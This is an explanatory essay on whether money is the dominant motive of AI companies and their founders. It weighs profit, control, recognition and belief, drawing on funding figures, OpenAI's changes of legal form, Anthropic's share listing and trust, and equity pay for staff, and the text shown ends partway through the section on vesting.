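# Is Money the Main Motive in AI Development? Profit, Power, Recognition and Belief Compared

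## What is being asked, and how motives can be compared

Private companies lead the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and observers disagree about what motivates these companies and their founders. Profit is a common explanation. Others are the wish to control a powerful technology, the hope of scientific credit, and beliefs about what AI will do to the world. The explanation people accept affects how they respond when a company warns about the dangers of AI. They will take the warning as marketing if they think profit explains nearly everything, and as a reason to act if they think the founders are sincere.

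Six companies come up repeatedly in the dispute. Most of the facts below come from the Associated Press's *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026).

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and is now a company worth $852 billion. Sam Altman runs it, and it plans to sell shares to the public in 2027.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI leaders founded it in 2021, among them Dario Amodei, its chief executive. Investors recently valued it at $965 billion, and it filed to go public on October 26, 2026.
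- Google DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis, is the AI laboratory of Google, which builds its Gemini models into search, maps and other products. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was worth $4.54 trillion in June 2026.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, merged in February 2026 with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which raised a record $86 billion when it went public in June.
- Meta, under Mark Zuckerberg, runs an AI agent called Muse, for which more than 10 million people in the US and Canada have set up accounts.
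- Microsoft gave OpenAI money and computing power to build ChatGPT, and used the same technology for its own assistant, Copilot.

People in the field call the companies that train the most capable models "frontier labs". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples.

Much of the money in the industry goes toward pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The term dates from 1997. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, it was first used to distinguish such AI from "expert systems", programs that followed hand-written rules and worked only in narrow fields, and interest in it revived in the 2010s. Companies still define AGI in different ways. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* describes a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined it as a system that could generate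 $100 billion in profit. Under that definition, achieving AGI also means making a fortune, so we can't tell a founder's motive from a stated wish to build it.

The builders' motives became a public question mainly in 2026. In July, senior staff at the largest AI companies asked the US government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up, ABC7 New York reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. Within days Amodei and Altman had both called for slower development, Huo (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*. Deliberately slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up is usually called "pacing". Six weeks later Anthropic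 filed to sell its shares. The same people were now warning about a race while competing in it and raising money from it. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh asked what such a warning means when it comes from someone who keeps competing.

In an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the warnings a ploy for regulatory capture, which is a firm's use of regulation to protect itself from competitors. The companies' leaders make similar charges against one another. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, arguing that it had left its founding mission in pursuit of profit. OpenAI replied that Musk just wanted a larger share of the company. Musk lost, but each side had tried to discredit the other by saying it was motivated by money.

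### Four motives and three kinds of actor

Money as a motive includes salary, investment returns and, above all, equity. Equity means ownership shares in a company, which often make up a large part of pay at AI firms.

Control is the power to decide what a company, or the AI it builds, does. It usually comes with ownership, but the two can be separated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock in Anthropic's filing, of which the company is offering only one for sale. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, reports that a company called Founder LLC will own a single "Class F" share, through which Amodei and six other people will hold 50.1% of the voting power. Public shareholders will never be able to outvote them, however much of the offered stock they buy. This arrangement makes it possible,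 at least in principle, to ask what control is worth to someone apart from the money.

Recognition means credit, prizes and standing among peers or the public. Hassabis has had more of it than any rival, having shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Curiosity, the wish to know how something works, differs from wanting credit for it, though the two are hard to distinguish in scientists' careers.

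Belief here means an ideological motive, a conviction about what AI will do to the world and who ought to build it. Such a conviction need not be cautious or altruistic. A person who thinks AI could kill everyone may refuse to work on it, or may conclude that careful people must build it before careless ones do. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) attributes the second view to Amodei, drawing on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose. So belief, like ambition, can lead someone to race as hard as anyone to build AI.

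All of this applies most naturally to individuals, who have motives in the ordinary sense. Companies do not have minds, so a company's "motive" means a pattern in its decisions, which results from its charter, shareholders, managers and market. The charter can make some difference. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation (*Form S-1*, 2026, cover), so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. States are a third kind of actor, with military and economic aims of their own. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes races between labs, between companies and between countries, and reports industry insiders' view that these may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

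Evidence about one kind of actor is weak evidence about another. The employees who signed the July letter wanted a slowdown, but their signatures do not show that their employers wanted one. A company can also pursue revenue when most of its staff joined for other reasons.

People with identical motives can also behave differently because they stand to gain different amounts. *Motivations and incentives around AGI* (Mironov, 2026) describes a hypothetical button that summons AGI, with a 20% chance that everyone dies and an 80% chance of great prosperity (the numbers are invented). If it goes well, an ordinary person gets some share of the prosperity. The chief executive or head of state whose AGI it is may, in much of that 80%, come close to ruling the world. Both face the same risk of death, so the leader has more reason to press the button without being greedier or more reckless than anyone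 else. It would therefore be wrong to infer an unusual character from the decision to press it alone.

### What "dominant" can mean

To call money the main motive, or the dominant one, is to make one of at least four different claims.

- Weight: money counts for more than anything else in a person's own mind.
- Leverage: a change in the financial rewards would alter more decisions than a change in any other reward.
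- Precedence: when money and another motive conflict, money wins.
- Survival: money decides which projects continue, whatever the individuals in them want.

These questions can have different answers for the same person at the same time. Imagine a researcher who cares most that AI turns out well and has job offers from three labs that seem about equally careful. Belief has the most weight for this researcher, but money has the leverage, because salary settles the choice between similar labs. A fourth lab then offers double the pay on condition that the researcher drop all safety work. The researcher refuses, so belief takes precedence. Money is again the answer on survival, because several other labs have closed for lack of capital and every offer the researcher received came from a lab that investors liked.

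Survival is the sense that people most often forget, because it does not require anyone to be greedy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals without it. If that claim is right, a lab whose leaders gave up recursive self-improvement on grounds of conscience would shrink, and labs that pursued it would fill the field. An outsider would see uniform commercial drive, but could not tell from that alone whether the founders had wanted money or whether those who wanted something else had gone out of business.

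Several well-known positions look less opposed once the senses of "motive" are separated. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that the incentives of a few dominant technology firms have shaped the whole field. The economist Tyler Cowen ranks control first. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the companies' safety warnings are sincere. The AI Now Institute's claim is mostly about survival and Alexander's is about what certain people think, so both could be true.

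A related mistake is to infer a motive from an effect. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* summarizes an essay in *Noema* magazine whose thesis is that talk of superintelligence works as an apparatus of power, because it turns questions about corporate accountability and lost jobs into abstract puzzles and leaves a small group of technologists in charge of the future. Such talk may have that effect, but it could do so even if every technologist involved were frightened and honest, so the effect alone is weak evidence that anyone wanted control.

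### A simple model of choice

A small piece of arithmetic makes the comparison of motives more exact. Suppose that a person facing several options gives each one a value V and picks the highest:

V = a·M + b·C + c·R + d·B

M is the money an option brings, C is the control, R is the recognition, and B is how far the option advances the person's beliefs about AI. The weights a, b, c and d measure how much the person cares about one unit of each good.

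The weights alone do not rank the motives. Counting money in dollars instead of billions makes its weight, a, a billion times smaller without changing anything about the person. A choice depends on each weight multiplied by the difference between the options, which is why salary could decide for a researcher who cared more about safety. Survival is outside the formula because it concerns which options are available. The model also assumes that people will give up any one thing for enough of another. Some people refuse to do certain things whatever they are offered, and for them it is more accurate to remove those options before calculating.

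The formula also brings out the main difficulty in this subject, which is that people often want money as a means to something else. Philosophers call such a want instrumental. Let each extra unit of money buy, besides its ordinary pleasures, k units of control, m units of recognition and n units of progress on a belief. The full value of that unit of money is then

a + b·k + c·m + d·n

and an observer who watches the person take the money learns something about the total and nothing about its parts. Picture two founders. One loves wealth for itself. The other is indifferent to wealth but is convinced that the world will be safer if the right company leads, and that leading takes compute: the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models need. Both court the same investors, sign the same customers and take their companies public in the same year. Michael Field, an equity analyst at Morningstar,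 told the Associated Press that AI companies are burning through cash to win the race and that public shares are the cheapest source of it. Going public looks like the purest case of wanting money, and yet the two founders would have done it for the same practical reason.

Professed belief may also be a means of getting money. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) describes claims that AGI is near as central to the companies' sales pitch for investment. Any of the four goods can serve any other. For example, control of a company can make its holder rich, and fame helps with hiring.

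A founder who wants wealth and one who believes in a purpose would act differently only when making money no longer serves that purpose. An investor might offer a large sum on terms that would hand the company to people the believer distrusts. A government might offer free compute with no profit attached, which should appeal to the believer much more than to the founder who wants wealth. How founders use a fortune once they have it is also evidence of their motives. Such situations are rare, and most of a company's ordinary business gives very little evidence of why its founders do the work.

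### Two worked examples

Suppose a founder must choose between a $3 billion stake with control of the company and a $10 billion stake without control, and chooses the $3 billion stake. The founder has given up $7 billion for control, and so appears to value it at $7 billion or more.

That conclusion holds only if control brings no later wealth and serves no belief. Suppose the founder expects to run the company better than anyone else would, adding $5 billion to the value of the stake. That leaves $2 billion of the $7 billion sacrifice to explain. If the founder would also pay $2 billion to keep the technology away from people who might misuse it, the choice can be explained without any love of power. Recognition could also account for the remaining $2 billion, since founders who keep their companies also stay in the news. We can infer from the choice that everything that came with control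 was together worth at least $7 billion to the founder, but not how much of that came from each motive.

The dollar figure misleads in another way, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who has many. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility: satisfaction rises with the natural logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of a fortune feels the same, whatever its size. Going from $3 billion to $10 billion then yields a gain of

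ln(10 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.2

An employee who goes from $100,000 to $10 million gains

ln(10,000,000 ÷ 100,000) = ln(100) ≈ 4.6

On this scale, the employee's extra $9.9 million is worth nearly four times as much as the founder's extra $7 billion. The founder gains about as much as someone whose wealth grows from $100,000 to $333,000, and plenty of people have turned down a gain of that size for a job they liked better.

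If this is roughly right, money should have less leverage over founders who are already billionaires than over their staff, and a founder's refusal of billions deserves less admiration (or suspicion) than the size of the sum suggests. It may not be right, because logarithmic utility is a convenient assumption about private comfort. It ignores people who treat wealth as a score in a contest with other billionaires, and it fails for anyone who wants money as a means to something else. For a founder who wants to build AI, a second data centre may add as much as the first did, so the difference between $3 billion and $10 billion might be worth nearly the full $7 billion. Even so, $7 billion is small compared with what an AI company spends. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's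 filing, about sixty times that sum.

### What counts as evidence of a motive

Nobody can directly observe how much each motive matters to a person, so the argument depends on indirect evidence. Evidence helps to the extent that it is more likely under one motive than under another. Suppose a sincerely worried chief executive would warn the public about AI with a probability of 80%, and one who cared only about the share price would do so with a probability of 60%, because warnings also make the product sound powerful. An observer who started at even odds and then heard a warning should think sincerity about 57% likely. If the executive instead did something that a sincere person would do 30% of the time and an insincere one only 5% of the time, the same observer should think sincerity about 86% likely. These numbers are made up, but the difference between the results shows why some kinds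 of evidence are more useful than others.

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence of motive and the weakest. Alexander lists several cynical explanations of the companies' warnings, including that they advertise the product's power, distract from harms happening now, or help bring about rules only big companies can meet. Alexander rejects all of them, but if any were true, a chief executive would still say roughly what a frightened one would say. It is fair to discount a statement when the speaker stands to gain from it. When OpenAI's chief global affairs officer published an essay on policy, Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute objected that a private company was advocating policies for its own benefit (quoted on the institute's *Press* page). That self-interest makes the essay weaker evidence of motive, though it has no bearing on whether the policies are good.

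Statements are more informative when compared across speakers. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the chiefs of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia mostly dismiss or minimize the risk of extinction, while the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have warned of it. If such warnings were simply good for business, more of the industry should have taken them up. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a young lab and an established seller of chips or phones may profit from different messages. The same post observes that Altman and others began to play the risk down as their companies grew and faced pressure from investors and regulators, which suggests that incentives affect what even worried people say. The audience matters too. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's filing, which addresses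 investors, mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Private records should be better evidence of motive, because the speaker has less reason to perform. One much-quoted exchange dates from 2017, when Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as its policy and ethics adviser. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how a coalition of labs might avert a catastrophic arms race. Hedley told *The New Yorker*, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to two questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

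This story is limited evidence of motive. It is one participant's memory, published about nine years later, of a meeting where that participant's proposal was not adopted. Even if the account is accurate, it does not separate the motives, because a person who wanted to be rich would ask those questions, and so would one who wanted to run the leading company or one who believed that OpenAI had to win for the world's sake. Private records also reach the public through leaks, lawsuits and interviews with people who have fallen out with their employers, so the sample is lopsided. Even private remarks have an audience, often staff whose good opinion an executive needs.

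When people give up one good to get another, their choice is better evidence of their motives than talk alone. Three such choices are hard to explain by money. Alexander cites two of them. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity, and Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. The third is described by a reader commenting on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, who declined to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, so as not to add to the danger or seem to endorse the company.

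A financial sacrifice should be measured by what the person expected to lose at the time. Anthropic's value has since grown several hundredfold, but the investor who said no was turning down a risky stake in a small company, so its current value overstates the sacrifice. The person's existing wealth matters too. On the logarithmic scale, someone with $20 million who gives up another $10 million loses about 0.4, while someone with $100,000 who gives up $2 million loses about 3, a far larger sacrifice. Umoh argues that the longer people stay in a system they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from a bid for absolution. It is also hard to tell from a refusal of money which other motive was at work, since a public resignation can bring a good deal of recognition. Finally, the people who leave are not representative of those who stay.

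What companies fail to do is also evidence of their motives, and critics rely on it heavily. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, a LessWrong post, rahulxyz (2026) argues that outsiders should ignore everything the labs say about risk. According to the post, the chief executives signed a joint statement on the danger of extinction in 2023 but then did almost nothing to slow down, and the labs kept releasing stronger models after the calls for pacing in September 2026. This is a strong reason to distrust the labs' promises, but it is weaker evidence of their motives, because it doesn't account for the options they really had. The limits Amodei proposed depend on the whole industry acting together. A company might rank "everyone slows down" first, "everyone races" second and "we alone slow down" last. It would then keep racing until there was an agreement, just as a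 company that cared only about profit would. Telling the two apart would require seeing how each behaves when a binding agreement is actually on offer, and what each will give up to bring one about.

The best answer to the charge that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products is that people believed in it before there was any money in doing so. Alexander points to a 62-page record of a strategy debate from October 2013, in which Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, and others. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei worried about an arms race between labs and hoped to get them to cooperate. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that these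 concerns go back decades, to well before the companies existed, and so cannot have begun as a publicity stunt. Krueger allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate them to promote a product.

Knowing that someone held a belief early on rules out one explanation of where it came from, but doesn't show how much it influences them now, after thirteen years and with most of a trillion dollars at stake. People are good at convincing themselves that their principles require what also benefits them. An early date also doesn't separate belief from a desire for control, since "this technology is dangerous" very easily leads to "so I had better be the one who builds it". The early record makes it very likely that Amodei's fear was real in 2013. Whether it takes precedence over money in 2026 depends on what he does when the two conflict.

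## How the cost of building AI gives investors a say

Whatever Amodei believed in 2013, acting on it by building large AI models required a great deal of other people's money. Because AI companies need that money, profit can shape what they do even if the people who run them care little about profit.

AI companies improve their models largely by using more computing power, both to train them and to run them for customers, and they have to commit to it before they know what a model will earn. Young companies usually can't pay for this from sales, so they turn to investors. Investors receive shares, sometimes with votes or contractual conditions attached, and expect those shares to gain value. Managers who will need more money next year then have a reason to prefer decisions that bring in revenue soon, because the next investors will look at revenue before they commit. Even investors who have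 no votes and give no orders can influence managers, because they can decline to invest again.

### What the companies spend and earn

| Company | Period | Revenue | Profit or loss | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | about $10 billion | $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss | about $20.9 billion in adjusted costs |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion operating loss | $17.5 billion in operating costs |
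| Alphabet (Google) | 2025 | $403 billion | $132 billion net profit | $91 billion in capital spending |
| Meta | 2025 | $201 billion | $60 billion net profit | $72 billion in capital spending |

OpenAI has the widest gap between income and costs. Its sales nearly tripled in a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026), but it still spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, down from $2.50 three months earlier. The adjusted loss of about $10.9 billion leaves out some costs, including $2.6 billion of stock given to staff, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) explains, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Adding the stock back brings the quarter's loss to $13.5 billion.

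Anthropic comes much closer to covering its costs from revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) draws on the amended filing of November 2, which shows quarterly revenue about twelve times higher than a year before. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third, mainly because it rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice and took a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. Over nine months it lost $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion.

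Anthropic's larger costs are still to come. It has signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, which it will pay over roughly two decades. The total is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

Anthropic has hardly needed its investors' money so far. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion before its share listing in November and still held $131 billion. The listing and a private sale alongside it brought in about $105 billion more, before the banks took up their option on extra shares. The total of about $236 billion is roughly a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend, and the rest has to come from customers or further investors. Anthropic therefore depends on investors mostly to fund its future plans, while OpenAI needs them to cover its current costs.

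Google and Meta differ from both because they can pay for AI with advertising profits. Meta's capital spending exceeded its net profit, but it didn't make a loss because accountants spread the cost over several years. Alphabet's capital spending was about 69% of its net profit. Both figures include spending on things other than AI.

### OpenAI's three legal forms

OpenAI began as an attempt to avoid this kind of pressure. At its launch in December 2015, it called itself a nonprofit whose research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", as the journalist Brian Merchant recounts in a study of AI business models for the AI Now Institute. Its backers included Musk, Altman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business. It aimed to pay enough to hire researchers away from Google. But a nonprofit has no shares to sell, so OpenAI could raise money only through donations.

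In 2019, OpenAI created a company controlled by its nonprofit's board and let investors buy into it. The company capped their returns, at 100 times the amount invested for the earliest investors. An investor in that first group who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Altman in November 2023, but its control proved weaker in practice. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Microsoft, which had supplied about $10 billion in money and computing power, had no vote on the board, but it had compute and could offer the whole staff jobs. The staff also had their own reasons, including their shares, so investors' money was only part of why the board lost. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, takes the episode as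 a sign that OpenAI may already have moved far from its original commitments.

Late in 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would become a shareholder and fund charitable work from its stake, while the business became a public benefit corporation. The Elysian describes critics' fear that the company would then answer to investors such as SoftBank, the Japanese group leading a $40 billion funding round. Under SoftBank's terms, the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. These terms are direct evidence of investors' influence, which outsiders usually have to infer.

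SoftBank got the restructuring, though not in the form OpenAI originally planned. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control through its power to appoint the company's directors. At the conversion, the foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns.

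OpenAI's October 2025 compromise with the attorneys general may not last. If the company's structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

### Anthropic's trust and its share listing

Anthropic never had to convert, because it was a public benefit corporation from the start and could always sell shares. Its 2021 charter, which Willison (2026) quotes, committed it to developing AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". The current wording is "the long-term benefit of humanity".

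Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes how voting power is divided. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The founders hold a majority of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees receive stock that lets them vote on a few limited questions. Strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting stock.

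The Trust is less secure than it looks. In June, Fortune described a paper that preferred Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's but pointed out that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust's role. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trustees, and he thinks the Trust serves good corporate governance more than AI safety. On that reading, the people who can override the Trust include those who set it up, so it protects the mission only as long as they want it to.

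Big partners also have influence beyond their shares. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor newsletter written before the prospectus became public, puts Amazon's investment commitment at up to $33 billion, part of it conditional on milestones. Google is another large shareholder, and Anthropic has promised to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. A supplier of scarce chips can put pressure on a customer even without voting rights. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says Anthropic's success depends on continued access to capital and compute, winning business customers quickly, and making it hard for them to leave.

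Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and trading began on November 19, 2026. It reported a final total of 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), or $93.5 billion at that price. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) calls the offering the biggest on record.

That valuation carries an expectation, which some rough arithmetic makes visible. Suppose shareholders want a return of 10% a year and receive no dividends. In ten years the company must be worth

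$1.5 trillion × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ $3.9 trillion

If the market then values Anthropic at 25 times its annual profit, the company must be earning about $156 billion a year, more than Alphabet earned in 2025. If Anthropic looks unlikely to reach that profit, public shareholders can't vote the founders out, but they can sell their shares. That would lower the share price, so Anthropic would raise less from each new share the next time it needs money, and the shares its staff own would be worth less.

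These buyers knew that a public benefit corporation does not always have to put profit first. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock lower for this reason. The shares still sold above the $70 to $78 range that Anthropic first proposed (Vonk, *Anthropic goes public*, 2026).

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning in the company's prospectus about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and another that no insurer, perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. These disclosures are poor evidence that Anthropic puts its mission first, because companies list risks partly to protect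 themselves from lawsuits, and doing so requires little of them.

In an addition made in the November amendment, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently" reach the point at which its safety policy treats AI as dramatically speeding up AI progress. That would trigger further safety requirements, which could raise Anthropic's costs while it is also paying for the compute it has ordered.

### Does financial interest always prevail?

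In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, written for the AI Now Institute, Maroussia Lévesque (2026), a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares the legal forms of three companies with their conduct. Google is an ordinary for-profit corporation, OpenAI has passed through three legal forms, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. All three say they exist to benefit humanity, but Lévesque concludes that they all end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

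Lévesque's explanation is that AI is expensive. Companies must keep raising money to train and run their systems, so they have weak incentives to put the mission first when doing so would hurt the business. Announcing the study in *Coming Soon*, Lévesque (2026) adds that approaching share listings increase the pressure and that going public will weaken the mission further.

If companies with three different legal forms behave the same way, legal form probably doesn't determine their behavior, and a shared need for capital is an obvious alternative explanation. But three companies is a small sample, and Google fits this explanation badly because it can pay for most of its AI work itself. If Google behaves like the labs that depend on investors' money, then competition for customers, or the ordinary duties of a listed company, may explain that behavior better than fundraising does. One clear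 exception would also be enough to refute the conclusion, because it uses the word "any".

Google's handling of chatbots supports Lévesque on the outcome but illustrates the difficulty with the explanation. According to Merchant, Google had the technology for a product like ChatGPT but held back, partly for fear of public anxiety and bad press. That caution was itself partly commercial. When ChatGPT became a success in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" and hurried out a competitor. Google set its caution aside once it threatened the business, and no investor had to withhold money to make that happen.

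OpenAI's decision to carry advertising is a better example, because financial need clearly overcame a stated reluctance. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman had called advertising in a chatbot "unsettling" and a "last resort" before OpenAI introduced it in February 2026. By August, advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, a little over 2% of what OpenAI loses at its current rate. It is less clear whether the decision went against the mission, because advertising can also pay for free access to AI. OpenAI's restructuring is a mixed case, because investors got their uncapped returns but the nonprofit kept its right to choose the board.

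Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the hardest case for Lévesque. As Nolan recounts, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk. Anthropic has been fighting the label in court, with mixed results, and told investors that the conflict could do it "significant reputational harm" and drive customers away.

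Anthropic's refusal to give in to the Pentagon should count as an exception, because, judged by what the company could foresee at the time, it put a large customer at risk for an uncertain benefit. One could still find a financial reason for the refusal, such as goodwill among other customers and employees, but nearly any sacrifice could be explained this way. If a company that gives in is protecting its revenue and one that refuses is protecting its reputation, then financial interest would explain either decision.

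Anthropic's donation matching led to a $2.0 billion charge in the last full quarter before the company went public. Without that charge, it would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss. The program may help to recruit and keep staff, so it isn't purely a gift, but a company concerned only with its first impression on the stock market would have had reason to delay it.

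Neither exception threatened Anthropic's place among the leading labs. Its revenue rose almost 50% in the third quarter while the Pentagon dispute continued. Slowing development could threaten that place, and Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will take the other steps only if the whole industry does. The cases therefore support a narrower conclusion than Lévesque's. AI companies sometimes give up revenue for a principle, but none of these cases shows one giving up its access to the capital and compute it needs to remain a leading lab.

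### The selection argument

Competition between labs could explain that pattern, regardless of anyone's character. Suppose two labs start with the same amount of compute. The first takes money on whatever terms investors offer and triples its compute every year. The second accepts money only on terms that leave its mission unchanged, and its compute grows by 50% a year. After five years the first has 243 times its original compute and the second about 7.6 times, a 32-fold difference. The first lab probably has the better models, which attract customers and researchers.

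If this happens across an industry, all the leading companies will be ones that were willing to raise money commercially, whether their founders are greedy or idealistic.

Selection can also happen inside one company. OpenAI survived when donations ran short, but it changed its legal form, and later changed it again. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for a company's gradual loss of its social mission under market pressure and weak legal safeguards. Drift changes what a surviving company does, but selection among companies would still affect which ones survive even if none drifted.

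The selection argument is hard to test because the labs that refused money, or never started for lack of it, left few traces. Selection also affects only what a company needs to keep up, so a company has room for choice when it has money to spare and its owners can't dismiss its managers. Anthropic has a lot of room for choice, with well over $200 billion and a founders' share that outvotes public shareholders. Selection would therefore not be a good excuse if Anthropic behaved exactly like a company without such protections.

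The process also does not necessarily favor the most commercial founders. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those that followed the railroad boom could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. The survivors would then be the firms with the largest reserves, quite possibly Google and Meta.

People who think the founders are sincere can accept nearly all of this. They can reply that capital may be only a means, in which case selection favors founders with a cause as much as founders who want to be rich. This answers the claim that founders care most about money, but it is a much weaker answer to the claim that money decides what gets built. A company that has promised to spend $895.4 billion must get most of it from sales or new investment, whatever its founders wanted the compute for, and that obligation constrains each later decision.

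### Whether losses count against a profit motive

AI companies may be chasing profit even though one of them has lost more than $10 billion in three months, because an investor can lose money for years in pursuit of a profit. Suppose an investor can buy an entire lab for $200 billion, and the lab has a 20% chance of one day being worth $2 trillion and is otherwise worthless. The lab is worth $400 billion on average, so an investor who cared only about money, and could afford to lose the $200 billion, would buy it.

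OpenAI's early indifference to revenue is ambiguous evidence about motive. In 2019 Altman told an audience that "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue" and that OpenAI would ask its finished AGI to work out a return for investors. Merchant sees no reason to doubt that Altman meant it, and points out that interest rates were then very low and investors had grown used to companies such as Uber and WeWork, which lost money every year while promising enormous scale. The lack of a business plan did not stop profit-seeking people from investing, so it can't show that profit was unimportant to them. It is slightly better evidence about Altman, who could have run an ordinary software company with a much clearer source of revenue.

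Some reported losses aren't losses in the everyday sense. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 was a result of its rising value, not a sacrifice to its mission. Mowshowitz explains that the company's value had risen so much that accountants had to revalue notes that would turn into shares. Its cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

When OpenAI spends more than it earns, investors cover the difference, while founders and staff who own shares can grow richer as long as the valuation keeps rising. A company's losses therefore reveal little about how willing its founders and staff are to make sacrifices. Revenue that a company turns down is better evidence, provided that turning it down does not help the company grow. The Pentagon contract comes closer to meeting that condition than OpenAI's $10.9 billion does.

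## What pay and equity do to founders and staff

AI companies pay staff largely in shares, so how rich employees become depends on the valuations investors set. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees held a reported $232 billion of its stock, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, though early employees probably hold far more than this year's recruits. Sums this large could affect whether employees leave and what they say publicly while they stay.

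### How equity pay works

Employees paid in equity usually earn their shares gradually, typically over four years, in a process called vesting. Those who leave early forfeit any unvested shares. There is usually a waiting period before the first shares vest, which lasts a year in much of the technology industry and six months at Anthropic.

Vesting becomes a stronger reason to stay when the share price rises. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million of stock that vests evenly over four years. After one year, $3 million is still unvested. If the share price then rises fivefold, the unvested stock is worth $15 million, or $5 million for each remaining year. A rival would now have to offer $5 million a year on top of salary to match the researcher's current pay, even though the company never granted a raise.

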